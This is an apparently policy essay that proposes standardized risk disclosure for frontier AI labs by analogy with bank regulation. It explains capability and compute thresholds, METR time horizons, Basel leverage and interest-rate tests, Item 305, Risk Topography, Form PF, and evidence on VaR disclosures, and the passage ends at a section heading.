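# Standardized Risk Disclosure for Frontier AI Labs: What Finance Teaches and What Labs Could Report

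## What would it mean to oversee AI labs by their disclosed risk?

Standardized risk disclosure is a form of oversight in which a regulator requires every firm in an industry to answer the same questions about its risks, in the same units and on the same dates. Banks must already report, among other things, how large their assets are relative to the owners' money that would absorb losses, and how much they would lose if interest rates moved by a set amount. Regulators could ask something similar of frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab would report how much harm its current position could cause, and how that amount would change if something specific went wrong.

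The cutoff for counting as a frontier company is a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, covers any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of frontier companies in the United States at five to ten, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

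### Rules that start at a threshold

Rules for these labs have mostly relied on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a rule or a lab's own policy starts to apply. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed while a model learns, can stand in for ability. Whoever writes the rule or policy specifies the threshold, how to test for it, and the duties that apply to any model that reaches it. For instance, a lab might decide that once a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the lab will guard the model's files more closely and release the model only with extra filters.

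The approach took shape around 2023, when Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers should test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted a policy of this kind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that under all three policies, reaching a threshold triggers stronger security and tighter control over release. Governments have instead relied on training compute, which seemed easier to measure. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶.

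### Why such rules age

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and the governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a question at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan use this release as their main evidence against compute thresholds. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below California's threshold. Much of the gain came from inference compute, the computing a model uses while it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British regimes and found that none attached any duty to inference.

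Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that developers need less training compute each year to reach a given ability. Increasingly capable models can therefore fall below the threshold. At the same time, computing gets cheaper and training runs grow, so the threshold starts to catch models that are no longer near the frontier.

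A regulator would also have to decide what computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, runs that crashed and had to restart, and learning that continues after a model's release. They accept that a regulator could answer these questions. However, the regulator would have to answer them again whenever training methods changed, and a lab near the threshold would have good reason to favour answers that kept it below.

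Compute thresholds are still useful, and Ansari would keep them as a first screen for models that need a closer look. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, offers a partial reply to the problem of inference. If a model needs a great deal of inference compute to become dangerous, perhaps only large computing clusters can supply it, and governments could already be watching those. This reply holds only if somebody is in fact watching the clusters.

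A threshold that names an ability directly avoids the counting problem. It does not avoid the pace of change, and the best-known measure of that pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, *p*, against the human time, *t*:

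*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

The numbers *a* and *b* differ from model to model. A model's time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half.

A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour job, since METR's tasks are tidier than most real work and its human timings come from people new to the project. A model's chance of success also differs from task to task, even among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

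In March 2025 Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), writing for METR, put the time horizon of frontier models at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By January 2026 METR (2026), using a larger set of tasks, estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly in public models and getting harder to measure. At a doubling every 131 days, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. If that pace held, a law that took two years to pass and come into force would apply to models with nearly fifty times the horizon of those it was written for.

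These figures are more reliable for how fast time horizons are growing than for how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same multiple can also represent different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found from 228 tasks and 26 models that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent gains are above the range where difficulty barely rises, which makes them harder to dismiss.

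This uncertainty is awkward for rule-writers because a duty that began at a 20-hour horizon would depend on the horizon's level, which is less certain than its growth rate. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about five months of progress, but those five months may determine whether the rule covers a model.

In May 2026 METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Replacing those tasks is slow. Having two experts attempt each of forty 30-hour tasks takes 2,400 hours of skilled labour, and a regulator can't use a threshold without a test that can measure whether a model has reached it.

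Updating the tests would not fix what I think is the most serious problem with capability thresholds.

 

If a rule starts to apply when a lab finds a dangerous ability in a model, the lab has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives "quite perverse", because much of what the public knows about these dangers comes from the labs' own research.

### Fixed questions, changing answers

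Under a disclosure regime, the regulator would fix the questions and the shocks (prescribed changes in some condition), and the labs' answers would change as their models do. The question "Is your model above this level?" becomes outdated when the level does. A question such as "How many outside systems can your models act on, and how would that number change if the access controls on your most capable model failed?" could remain in use for years, even if the answer changed every quarter.

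*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) comes closest to a full design for AI, though it covers only the systems that labs use internally. Its reporting template is based on Pillar 3, the disclosure part of the international Basel standards for banks, which standardizes what banks report and lets them choose how to manage their risks. A static template "would likely calcify", so the design includes a review at least once a year. It also keeps some capability triggers, which tighten controls as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold that the regulator declared in advance, without waiting for the regular figures.

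Four kinds of figure could go into a lab's report, and readers easily confuse them. A family with a mortgage has all four.

| Kind of figure | What it gives | The family's version |
|---|---|---|
| Level (exposure) | How much is at stake now | The family has $500,000 tied up in one house. |
| Ratio (leverage) | The stake divided by the cushion that absorbs losses | Only $100,000 of that is the family's own money, so its leverage is five. |
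| Sensitivity | The effect of moving one condition by a fixed amount | If house prices fall by 1%, the family is $5,000 poorer. |
| Stress test | The outcome when many things go wrong together | Prices fall by a fifth, the mortgage rate jumps and one parent loses a job: does the family keep the house? |

A neighbour with an identical house and only $50,000 of their own money in it has the same exposure and the same sensitivity in dollars, but twice the leverage, so a 10% fall in prices wipes out their stake. None of these figures can therefore replace the others. Some are also harder to apply to AI. A lab's exposures could perhaps be counted, but it is far from obvious what corresponds to the family's own money when the loss is harm to strangers. METR's doubling time describes change, but it is not a sensitivity. It tracks what happened while methods, computing and spending all changed together,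 whereas a sensitivity measures the effect of changing one named condition by a set amount.

### Who would read the figures

A regulator would want numbers it could compare and add up across labs, as well as details too sensitive to publish, such as how an intruder got past a safeguard. Investors care about harm mainly to the extent that the company will have to pay for it. An insurer needs to know how likely a loss is as well as how large, and exposure doesn't measure likelihood. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the commentator Lorica (2026) thinks credible independent assessments could help insurers and companies choosing between models. He doubts that an insurance market would work until someone can price risks with so little history behind them.

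Most people will never read a table of sensitivities, so they need a short, honest account of what the figures mean from someone competent to judge them. Private testing firms could supply it, much as rating agencies do for bonds. But Lorica notes that before the financial crisis, the agencies took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave many shaky securities top grades.

### The firm as the unit

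A report also needs a subject, either each model or the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who make the closest policy argument for this kind of reporting, favor the company. They would regulate any developer that passes a threshold such as annual spending on AI research. Their illustrative wording sets it at $1 billion in the past or current calendar year. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. A high enough threshold also exempts start-ups.

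Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper reason is that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A lab might let a foreign state steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the serious risk might come only from using the two together. They think AI labs are more like banks than drug makers. Once a drug has shipped, little that its maker does can make it riskier, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. But a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight.

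If disclosure covers a lab as a whole rather than each model, nobody has to define a "new model". Labs constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a duty to report on each new one invites argument over which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a lab could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found across all its systems, and on the tests it ran to look for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or substantially increase the risk of severe harm.

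Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They answer that courts and bank regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be easy to notice. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models well behind the frontier, a rule for big spenders will miss them. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. A spending threshold probably goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, but it too relies on a proxy for danger, in this case the company's size.

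Their argument is also stronger on who should report than on what should be reported. They leave the requirements open, from simple transparency to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, and do not propose prescribed shocks. They want rules about models to play a smaller part but do not ask for those rules to be removed. Mehta, writing from a banking perspective, also kept capability triggers.

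Anyone who wants to drop the capability thresholds has to show that a lab's figures would reveal a dangerous ability at least as early as a direct test would, and that somebody would then have to act. A lab may not be able to fill in the form without running the same tests. It is still an open question whether disclosure can replace capability rules or only add to them.

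## How do leverage and sensitivity disclosures work in finance?

Two banks can have the same leverage but very different sensitivities. For example, two imaginary banks, Longdate and Shortdate, each have assets of 100, funded by 6 of equity (the owners' money) and 94 of deposits. Each holds 40 of its assets in government bonds, but Longdate's bonds repay in five years and Shortdate's in six months.

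Suppose interest rates rise by two percentage points. Nobody will now pay full price for a bond that earns the old rate, so the bonds lose value, and they lose more the longer the buyer would be stuck with that rate. Investors measure this with duration, the average time until a bond's payments arrive, with each payment weighted by its present value. A bond that makes a single payment in five years has a duration of 5. A five-year bond that also pays interest along the way has a slightly shorter one. For small changes in rates:

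loss ≈ value of the bonds × duration × rise in rates

Longdate loses about 40 × 5 × 0.02 = 4, and Shortdate loses 40 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.4. Longdate's equity falls from 6 to 2, while Shortdate's falls only to 5.6. Both had reported leverage of just under 17 the day before.

The rule is an approximation, and its error grows with the size of the shock. If rates rise from 3% to 5%, a single payment due in five years loses 9.2% of its value, while the rule gives 10%. Longdate might also keep reporting equity of 6 after the loss, because accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity.

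The example also leaves out Longdate's liabilities. If Longdate had funded its bonds with five-year debt at a fixed rate, it would have gained on the debt roughly what it lost on the bonds. Some firms lose when rates fall. *Risk Topography* (Brunnermeier, Gorton and Krishnamurthy, 2011) describes a firm with 20 of equity and 80 of five-year debt at 4.5%, which has lent out 100 for one year at 5%. It earns 5 a year and pays 3.6 in interest. If it can renew the loans only at 3%, it earns 3 and still pays 3.6. A reader who knew only that the firm's debt is 80% of its assets could not tell that it would lose when rates fall.

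### What the leverage ratio counts

The Basel III standards, which bank regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis, turn leverage upside down and set a floor:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital / total exposure ≥ 3%

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, including retained profits. Total exposure starts with the assets on the balance sheet and adds amounts for derivatives, securities lending and commitments such as undrawn credit lines. If Longdate and Shortdate have nothing in those extra categories, both start with a leverage ratio of 6%, twice the minimum. After the rise in rates, with bonds at market value, Shortdate's ratio is still 5.6%, but Longdate's is 2 / 96, or 2.1%, which is below the minimum.

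The leverage ratio ignores how risky the assets are, so a unit of cash counts the same as a unit lent to a failing shipping company. Regulators designed it this way as a safeguard against errors in Basel's other main ratio, which divides capital by *risk-weighted* assets. Large banks may use their own models to help set those weights, and the weights can be wrong. The risk-weighted ratio wouldn't have distinguished Longdate from Shortdate either. Its weights for bonds like theirs reflect the chance that the borrower defaults, and regulators commonly assign a weight of zero to bonds issued by a bank's own government.

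Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for simple measures in a 2012 speech, "The Dog and the Frisbee". A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Bank regulation, however, had grown more complex, from 30 pages in the first Basel agreement to 616 in the third. Haldane and Madouros argued that complex rules fitted to a short stretch of history can do worse than simple ones when the future differs from it. Among about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, they found that the plain leverage ratio was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing the banks that later failed from those that survived.

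Critics reply that a simple leverage limit encourages banks to buy riskier assets. If $100 of government bonds earns $3 and $100 of risky loans earns $7, and each requires $3 of capital, a bank short of capital has a reason to replace the bonds with loans. In 2020 the Federal Reserve let large banks exclude Treasury securities and reserves from the calculation for a year, partly to ease strains in the Treasury market, which suggests that the limit did discourage banks from holding safe assets. This incentive also weakens the statistical evidence. In 2006 few countries outside North America imposed a leverage limit, so most of the banks in that sample had no reason to adjust their assets to meet one. The ratio might predict failure less well once banks have adapted to a limit. Basel kept both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio.

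### One bank, several correct answers

Anyone who knew how much Longdate would lose if rates rose could see its problem. American companies have had to disclose this kind of information since 1997, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added Item 305 to Regulation S-K, its rules on what company filings must contain. Item 305 covers losses from changes in market prices, such as interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices. Smaller companies are exempt. A company chooses among three formats and may use different ones for different risks.

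| Format | What the company reports | What Longdate might report |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The terms and fair value of its holdings, with expected cash flows for each of the next five years and a total for later ones | 40 of bonds that repay in year five |
| Sensitivity analysis | The loss in earnings, cash flow or fair value from a hypothetical change, normally at least 10% of the current rate or price | A loss of 0.6 |
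| Value at risk (VaR) | The loss that a model says will not be exceeded over a set period with a stated probability, normally at least 95% | A loss of 0.2 |

The 0.6 assumes that interest rates are at 3%, so a tenth of that is 0.3 points, and 40 × 5 × 0.003 = 0.6. The 0.2 is a one-day VaR at 95%, assuming rates typically move by 0.06 points a day. Both figures are correct, as is the loss of 4 from a two-point rise. A reader who saw the three numbers without their assumptions would not realize they came from the same bank.

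Because the minimum shock is a percentage of the current rate, it shrinks as rates fall. When rates are at 0.5%, a 10% shock is only 0.05 percentage points, so Longdate can report a sensitivity of 0.1 even though its bonds are as vulnerable to a two-point rise as before.

The international accounting rules have a similar weakness. The finance professor Darrell Duffie notes that they require companies to show the effect of "reasonably possible" changes (Duffie (2011), in *Systemic Risk Exposures*), which leaves each company to judge what is possible. Investors in a single firm may be able to work with the resulting figures, though whether they learned much from them is a question for the studies of how markets responded. But a regulator can't compare a hundred firms' figures, or add them up, if each firm has tested different changes.

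### When the regulator sets the shock

In 2016, the Basel Committee set standard interest-rate tests for the loans, deposits and bonds that a bank does not trade. The bank calculates how the economic value of its equity would change under six scenarios: all rates up, all rates down, short-term rates up, short-term rates down, and two in which short and long rates move in opposite directions. For the US dollar, the shock to all rates is two percentage points. The bank publishes the results in its Pillar 3 report, the model for Mehta's AI template. If the worst scenario would reduce the economic value of equity by more than 15% of Tier 1 capital, supervisors treat the bank as an outlier and look more closely.

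Under the same prescribed shock, Longdate would lose 67% of its capital and Shortdate about 7%, a difference in risk that their leverage ratios do not show.

The shock is standard, but the bank still supplies many of the other inputs. Longdate's depositors can leave tomorrow, but many will stay for years at a low rate, and the bank has to estimate how many and for how long. If Longdate assumed that 40 of its deposits would behave like fixed-rate five-year debt, its reported loss would disappear.

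Basel goes further for the trading book, the positions that a bank buys and sells for short-term gain. There the regulator also sets the size of each shock and how closely the shocks move together. The bank first calculates its sensitivity to each factor on a list, such as the five-year interest rate in dollars. It multiplies that sensitivity by a risk weight, which stands for a severe move in the factor, to get a weighted sensitivity, *WS*. It then combines the weighted sensitivities:

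*K* = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ *WS*ᵢ *WS*ⱼ )

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation the regulator prescribes between factors *i* and *j*, and *K* is the capital the bank must hold against this group of positions.

Suppose Longdate moves its 40 of five-year bonds into the trading book. To hedge them, it borrows and sells 20 of ten-year bonds, each with a single payment at the end, so that it gains if their price falls. Value times duration is 200 on each side. If all rates rise by two points, Longdate loses 4 on the five-year bonds and gains 4 on the ten-year bonds, so a test that moves all rates by the same amount shows no risk.

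The trading-book method gives a different answer. The risk weight is 1.1 points for both the five-year and the ten-year rate, although banks may use a lower one for major currencies. The weighted sensitivities are therefore 2.2 in size with opposite signs, and the prescribed correlation between the two rates is about 0.97:

*K* = √(2.2² + 2.2² − 2 × 0.97 × 2.2 × 2.2) ≈ 0.54

The hedge greatly reduces Longdate's *K*. If Longdate had bought the ten-year bonds, the last term would be positive and *K* would be about 4.37. The hedge doesn't get full credit, because five-year and ten-year rates sometimes move differently. The regulator also doesn't fully trust its own correlations, so the bank repeats the whole calculation with higher and lower ones and uses whichever gives the largest total. For the hedged position, the lower correlation is 0.94, which raises *K* to 0.76.

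The method is attractive because any two banks with these positions get the same *K*. But if the committee has chosen a bad weight, every bank's figure is wrong in the same direction. The full method, which several jurisdictions have postponed, also has separate parts for options and defaults.

### The grid in "Risk Topography"

Item 305 and the Basel rules apply to firms individually. After the 2008 crisis, Brunnermeier and two other economists wanted to map risk across the whole financial system. In 2008 nobody could add up how much American finance stood to lose on housing. They compared regulators at the time to Presidents Hoover and Roosevelt, who had to fight the Depression with share indices and counts of loaded freight cars because nobody had yet compiled national accounts.

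They thought existing figures couldn't be fixed, and called the standard leverage measure "at best noisy, and more likely useless" as a guide to fragility. One of their examples is a firm with $20 of equity and $80 of debt that puts its $100 into US Treasury securities. Its leverage is 5 and its assets are among the safest available. But the firm has also sold credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's default, on 100 companies, with $10 of coverage on each. If four of those companies fail and creditors recover half of what they are owed, the firm owes 4 × $10 × 50% = $20, which wipes out its equity. The balance sheet didn't show this risk because selling the insurance required no initial outlay.

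Leverage can also overstate risk. In slides on the proposal, Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a dealer with $10 of equity who borrows $90 overnight and lends $90 overnight against the same collateral. The dealer's debt is nine times its equity, but the dealer has taken on little risk.

Basel's leverage ratio later dealt with part of this problem by counting the face value of credit insurance that a bank has sold. Under that rule, the firm with the swaps would have exposure of about $1,100 and a ratio of 1.8%, well below the minimum. But its ratio would be the same whether it had insured the safest companies in the country or the riskiest. Examples built to make leverage fail show that it can mislead, but not how often it does so among real banks, where Haldane and Madouros found it fairly informative.

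"Risk Topography" instead proposes that the regulator choose a set of factors and that each firm report what it would gain or lose as each one moves. Some are risk factors, such as house prices, share prices and exchange rates. Others are liquidity factors, which affect how easily a firm can raise cash. For example, a firm might be unable to borrow for one, three or six months, or the market for some type of loan might shut. Others are shocks specific to the firm, such as the default of its largest trading partner. Each factor moves in steps, so a firm would report the effect of house prices falling or rising by 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

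For every step, the firm reports the change in the value of its position and the change in its liquidity. Liquidity matters because a firm can hold good assets and still collapse if its lenders want their money back at once. To measure it, Brunnermeier and colleagues weight each asset by the share of its value that the firm could turn into cash immediately, so cash and Treasuries get a weight of 1. They weight each debt by how soon the lender can demand repayment, and overnight borrowing also gets 1. The Liquidity Mismatch Index is the weighted assets minus the weighted debts.

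In their example, a firm holds $50 of mortgage securities funded with $50 of overnight loans. If it can raise cash worth 90% of the securities, its liquidity index is 45 − 50 = −5. If nervous lenders will advance only 80%, the index falls to −10. Extending the example to falls in the securities' price gives a small grid, where each cell shows the change in value before the slash and the liquidity index after it.

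| Fall in security prices | Lenders advance 90% | Lenders advance 80% | Lenders advance 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / −5 | 0 / −10 | 0 / −15 |
| 10% | −5 / −9.5 | | |
| 20% | −10 / −14 | | −10 / −22 |

The firm fills in the whole first row and first column, where only one factor moves. It fills in an inner cell only when the regulator picks that combination, because with dozens of factors the full grid would be far too large to complete.

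The firm calculates every cell using its current position. It does not guess how it would respond, such as by selling assets or refusing to lend, which makes the results easier to check.

The inner cells matter because shocks can do more harm together than their separate results suggest. Suppose a US bank with $20 of equity owns $50 of Spanish mortgage securities, priced in euros, and has bought a contract that compensates it if the euro falls. A 25% fall in the euro costs the bank nothing because the contract pays out. If the firm on the other side of the contract fails while the euro is steady, the bank loses almost nothing. If both happen, the bank loses $12.50. If Spanish house prices also slump, the bank may be insolvent, even though each shock looked survivable on its own.

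To choose which combinations to test, Brunnermeier and colleagues would have each firm name the one it considers worst for itself every quarter. If many firms name the same combination, it goes into the next quarter's form. The core factors stay fixed over the years so that the answers form a history, and the regulator adds topical factors as concerns change. Their example of a topical factor is a crash in internet shares, which was worth testing in the late 1990s but much less so in 2007.

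### Adding up the firms

Because every answer is a dollar amount under the same shock, the regulator can add them up. If real-estate prices fall by 10%, everyone's losses across the economy should add up to the loss on all real estate. For contracts between two parties, the gains and losses should sum to zero. Suppose Longdate reports that it would gain 3 on a contract with Shortdate if rates rose, and Shortdate reports that it would lose 1 on the same contract. At least one of them is wrong, and the regulator can tell without inspecting either bank's models.

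This check needs wide coverage, since a gap in the total could just mean that the firm on the other side didn't have to report. Brunnermeier and colleagues would therefore collect answers from every firm with significant financial business, but ask small ones for less detail. The check also needs a single unit, and AI labs have no equivalent of the dollar for measuring both a stolen model and a misused one.

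The total gives only the first round of losses. Brunnermeier and colleagues imagine two identical banks that own the same mortgage securities, each planning to sell if prices fall by more than 5%. Either plan would work alone, but if both banks sell at once, they push the price down further and both plans fail. To estimate the losses that follow, a regulator needs a model of how firms behave under pressure. Brunnermeier and colleagues do not supply one, but they argue that years of regular answers would let researchers build and test such models, and that publishing the totals might persuade firms in a crowded position to exit early.

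The proposal relies on firms' own models to value their positions, on the grounds that regulators would struggle to reproduce the work of thousands of risk managers and that collecting every position and trade would leave them with a mass of data to summarize. The drawback is that two firms with the same holdings may report different losses, and one firm's figure may change because it updated its software. In a revised draft, Brunnermeier and colleagues add that regulators could base capital requirements on the reported sensitivities. That would give firms a financial interest in which model they use.

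### Duffie's 10-by-10-by-10

Duffie's scheme needs much less data. About ten of the most important financial firms would each report their gains or losses in about ten scenarios. For each scenario, they would also name the ten counterparties (the other parties to their contracts) with which they would gain or lose the most. That makes at most 1,000 counterparty entries each quarter. Firms would report each entry as both a change in market value and a cash flow, before and after collateral.

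His sample scenarios are few and severe:

- the default of a major entity
- a four-point change in all credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay
- a four-point shift in US interest rates
- a 25% change in the dollar, in the euro or in a major real-estate index
- a 50% change in energy prices or in world share prices

The duration rule estimates Longdate's loss from a four-point rise in rates at 8. Duffie warns that such shortcuts become inaccurate for some positions when shocks are large, and proposes that firms revalue every position at the new prices instead. Revaluing Longdate's positions for a rise from 3% to 7% gives a loss of about 7, which still exceeds its equity of 6.

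The regulator, rather than each firm, would interpret the scenario. To test the effects of a recession, it would convert the fall in national income into a list of price changes and loan losses, and give every firm the same list. This would remove much of the room for differences between models that "Risk Topography" accepts, but it would make the regulator responsible for the conversion.

Unlike the other designs, Duffie's includes a list of counterparties. He ranks them by the size of the gain or loss, because a large gain for one firm is a large payment that another must be able to make. A counterparty that appeared on many firms' lists would stand out even if it filed no report itself. *Introduction to "Risk Topography"* (Brunnermeier and Krishnamurthy, 2014) suggests that such reports might have pointed to AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008 after it had sold enormous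 amounts of credit insurance. That judgement is made in hindsight, but Duffie had presented a preliminary version of the idea to an advisory group at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in June 2007, before the crisis.

He acknowledges that the scheme would miss some risks. The hedge fund Amaranth lost about $6.5 billion on natural gas in 2006. It had bet on the difference between the prices of gas for March and April delivery, with positions of roughly equal size on each side, so a scenario that moved all energy prices together would have shown almost no loss. (Longdate's hedge has the same structure.) The scheme would also have missed the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, which spread across many small lenders and barely affected the biggest firms. To judge how serious a loss is, regulators would also have to separately collect figures for the firm's capital and cash.

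Duffie is more cautious about publication than Brunnermeier and colleagues, who want anonymized data open to everyone. He would let regulators publish summaries, such as the spread of results across firms. He worries that prompt disclosure of one firm's losses could start a run on it, and that traders would be less willing to take on large positions if they had to reveal them.

### What regulators built

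According to Brunnermeier and Krishnamurthy, regulators had implemented some of the measurement proposals in their book by 2014, and could implement Duffie's immediately because large firms already collected most of the information. Parts of both designs exist. Basel's interest-rate table, which is public, is one column of the "Risk Topography" grid. The Federal Reserve confidentially collects large banks' trading gains and losses under set price changes. Before the crisis reforms were complete, the UK's Financial Services Authority was surveying British banks on what they could lose to hedge funds. In July 2010 it put the largest potential exposure of any one bank to any one fund at about $600 million. Investors have also wanted common forms. SBAI, a standards body for hedge funds and their investors, maintains a twelve-section risk-reporting template in human-readable and machine-readable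 versions. The wider project is unfinished, since the economist David Aikman was still calling for sensitivity maps in 2026.

The closest thing to the grid in American law is Form PF, a confidential report filed by firms that manage hedge funds and other private funds. Congress ordered it in 2010, and the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) adopted it the following year. Managers of large hedge funds must report how specified changes in share prices, interest rates, credit spreads, currencies and commodity prices would affect each big fund, with everything else held constant. The SEC's *Form PF* requires them to list positions that gain from a rise separately from positions that lose. A fund like Amaranth would therefore show two large figures instead of a net total near zero.

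The form also collects the share of a fund's portfolio that the manager could sell within periods ranging from a day to more than a year, and the collateral exchanged with the fund's top five counterparties. These figures cover only present conditions, so the manager does not report how quickly the fund could sell after a 20% fall in share prices, or which counterparties would then owe it money. Form PF therefore includes the first column of the grid and a much-reduced version of Duffie's list, but does not link the two.

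The form also lets managers skip any factor they do not regularly include in formal tests. They tick a box to say either that the factor is irrelevant to the fund or that it is "relevant/not formally tested". This keeps costs down and avoids invented numbers. However, if a fund is exposed to something its manager has never modelled, the form gives no figure for it, though a regulator can see which managers ticked the second box.

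Since then, regulators have mostly argued over how much to collect. The SEC and CFTC adopted a more detailed version of Form PF in 2024 and have repeatedly delayed it. In April 2026 they proposed to cut it back. The plan, described in the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026), would raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion in private funds, and the threshold for the fuller reports from large hedge-fund managers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. The CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026) estimates that 65% fewer managers would file the fuller reports, while the reports' coverage of hedge-fund assets would fall only from 92% to 81%. The agencies' summary list of proposed cuts includes a detailed table of counterparty exposures, which a simpler table would replace, but not the market-factor question.

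At the end of August the agencies again postponed the compliance date for the 2024 version, to July 1, 2027, so they could consider comments on the proposal. Managers may keep using the older form until then, according to Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026).

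## Did standardized financial risk disclosures tell readers what they needed?

Researchers have tested most of these disclosures and found that the figures were fairly good at showing that one firm's risk had risen, but much worse at showing which of two firms was riskier. A regulator of AI labs would want to know both.

### Comparing a firm with its own past

Linsmeier, Thornton and colleagues (2002), in *The effect of mandated market risk disclosures on trading volume sensitivity*, found that trading volume in companies' shares became less sensitive to interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices after the companies made the disclosures required by Item 305. For example, if the oil price jumps and nobody outside an airline knows how much fuel it has already bought at the old price, investors who expect a large loss sell to investors who expect a small one. If the airline has reported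 what a rise in fuel prices would cost it, investors have less to disagree about, and the jump should cause less trading in its shares.

The test measures agreement rather than accuracy, since investors who all believe the same wrong figure also trade less. The evidence was uneven. An earlier draft found a consistent decline only for companies exposed to commodity prices. Still, the rules seem to have helped, even though they let each company choose its own format and shock. An investor following one company had little information before, so even an awkward figure was an improvement.

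Banks' VaR figures allow a more direct test, because banks also publish their trading revenue. If VaR is informative, a high figure should come before a period of volatile revenue. Philippe Jorion tested this in *How Informative Are Value-at-Risk Disclosures?* (2002), using the quarterly and annual reports of eight large US banks from the mid-1990s to 2000. The figures predicted the later variability of trading revenue reasonably well. Eight banks is a small sample, though, and the method doesn't show whether a reader could have used the figures to rank the banks.

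Hirtle's *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk* examines the capital that US banks had to hold against trading losses, which depended largely on their VaR. Changes in a bank's required capital strongly predicted changes in the volatility of its trading revenue. But for comparing banks, required capital added little to what readers could already learn from the size of each bank's trading account.

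One likely reason is that each bank's errors are fairly stable. Imagine two banks with the same true risk of 100. One bank's model always overstates risk by half, so it reports 150. The other bank's model always understates risk by a third, so it reports 67. Each figure rises when that bank's risk rises, but a reader who compares the two will think that one bank is more than twice as risky as the other.

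### More disclosure without more accuracy

In *The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks*, Pérignon and Smith (2010) used an index to measure how much US and international banks disclosed about their Value-at-Risk (VaR). They found that the amount generally rose between 1996 and 2005, but the quality did not improve. They judged quality by counting how often losses exceeded VaR and testing whether daily VaR helped predict the volatility of later trading revenue. Historical simulation, the most popular method, produced figures with very little information about future volatility.

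A bank that uses historical simulation applies the market moves from each of, say, the past 500 trading days to its current positions and calculates its VaR from the worst results. Calm days from last year count as much as turbulent days from last week. If daily moves in interest rates doubled in size, Longdate's correct one-day VaR would rise from 0.2 to about 0.4. But after a month, only 20 of the 500 days would reflect the change, and Longdate's reported VaR would have risen by about 4%.

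This may also explain why Jorion's results were more encouraging. A bank's positions can grow or shrink a great deal over several quarters, and that change shows up even in the figures from a model that responds slowly to the market. Pérignon and Smith used daily figures, which depend more on how quickly the model responds.

The financial crisis exposed the same weakness. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on two or three trading days a year. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) reports that the VaR of several large banks was highly conservative before the crisis, but that losses exceeded it too often during the crisis, and on days that were close together. A reader in 2006 would have seen conservative figures and had no warning that this was about to change.

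### Seventeen banks with the same positions

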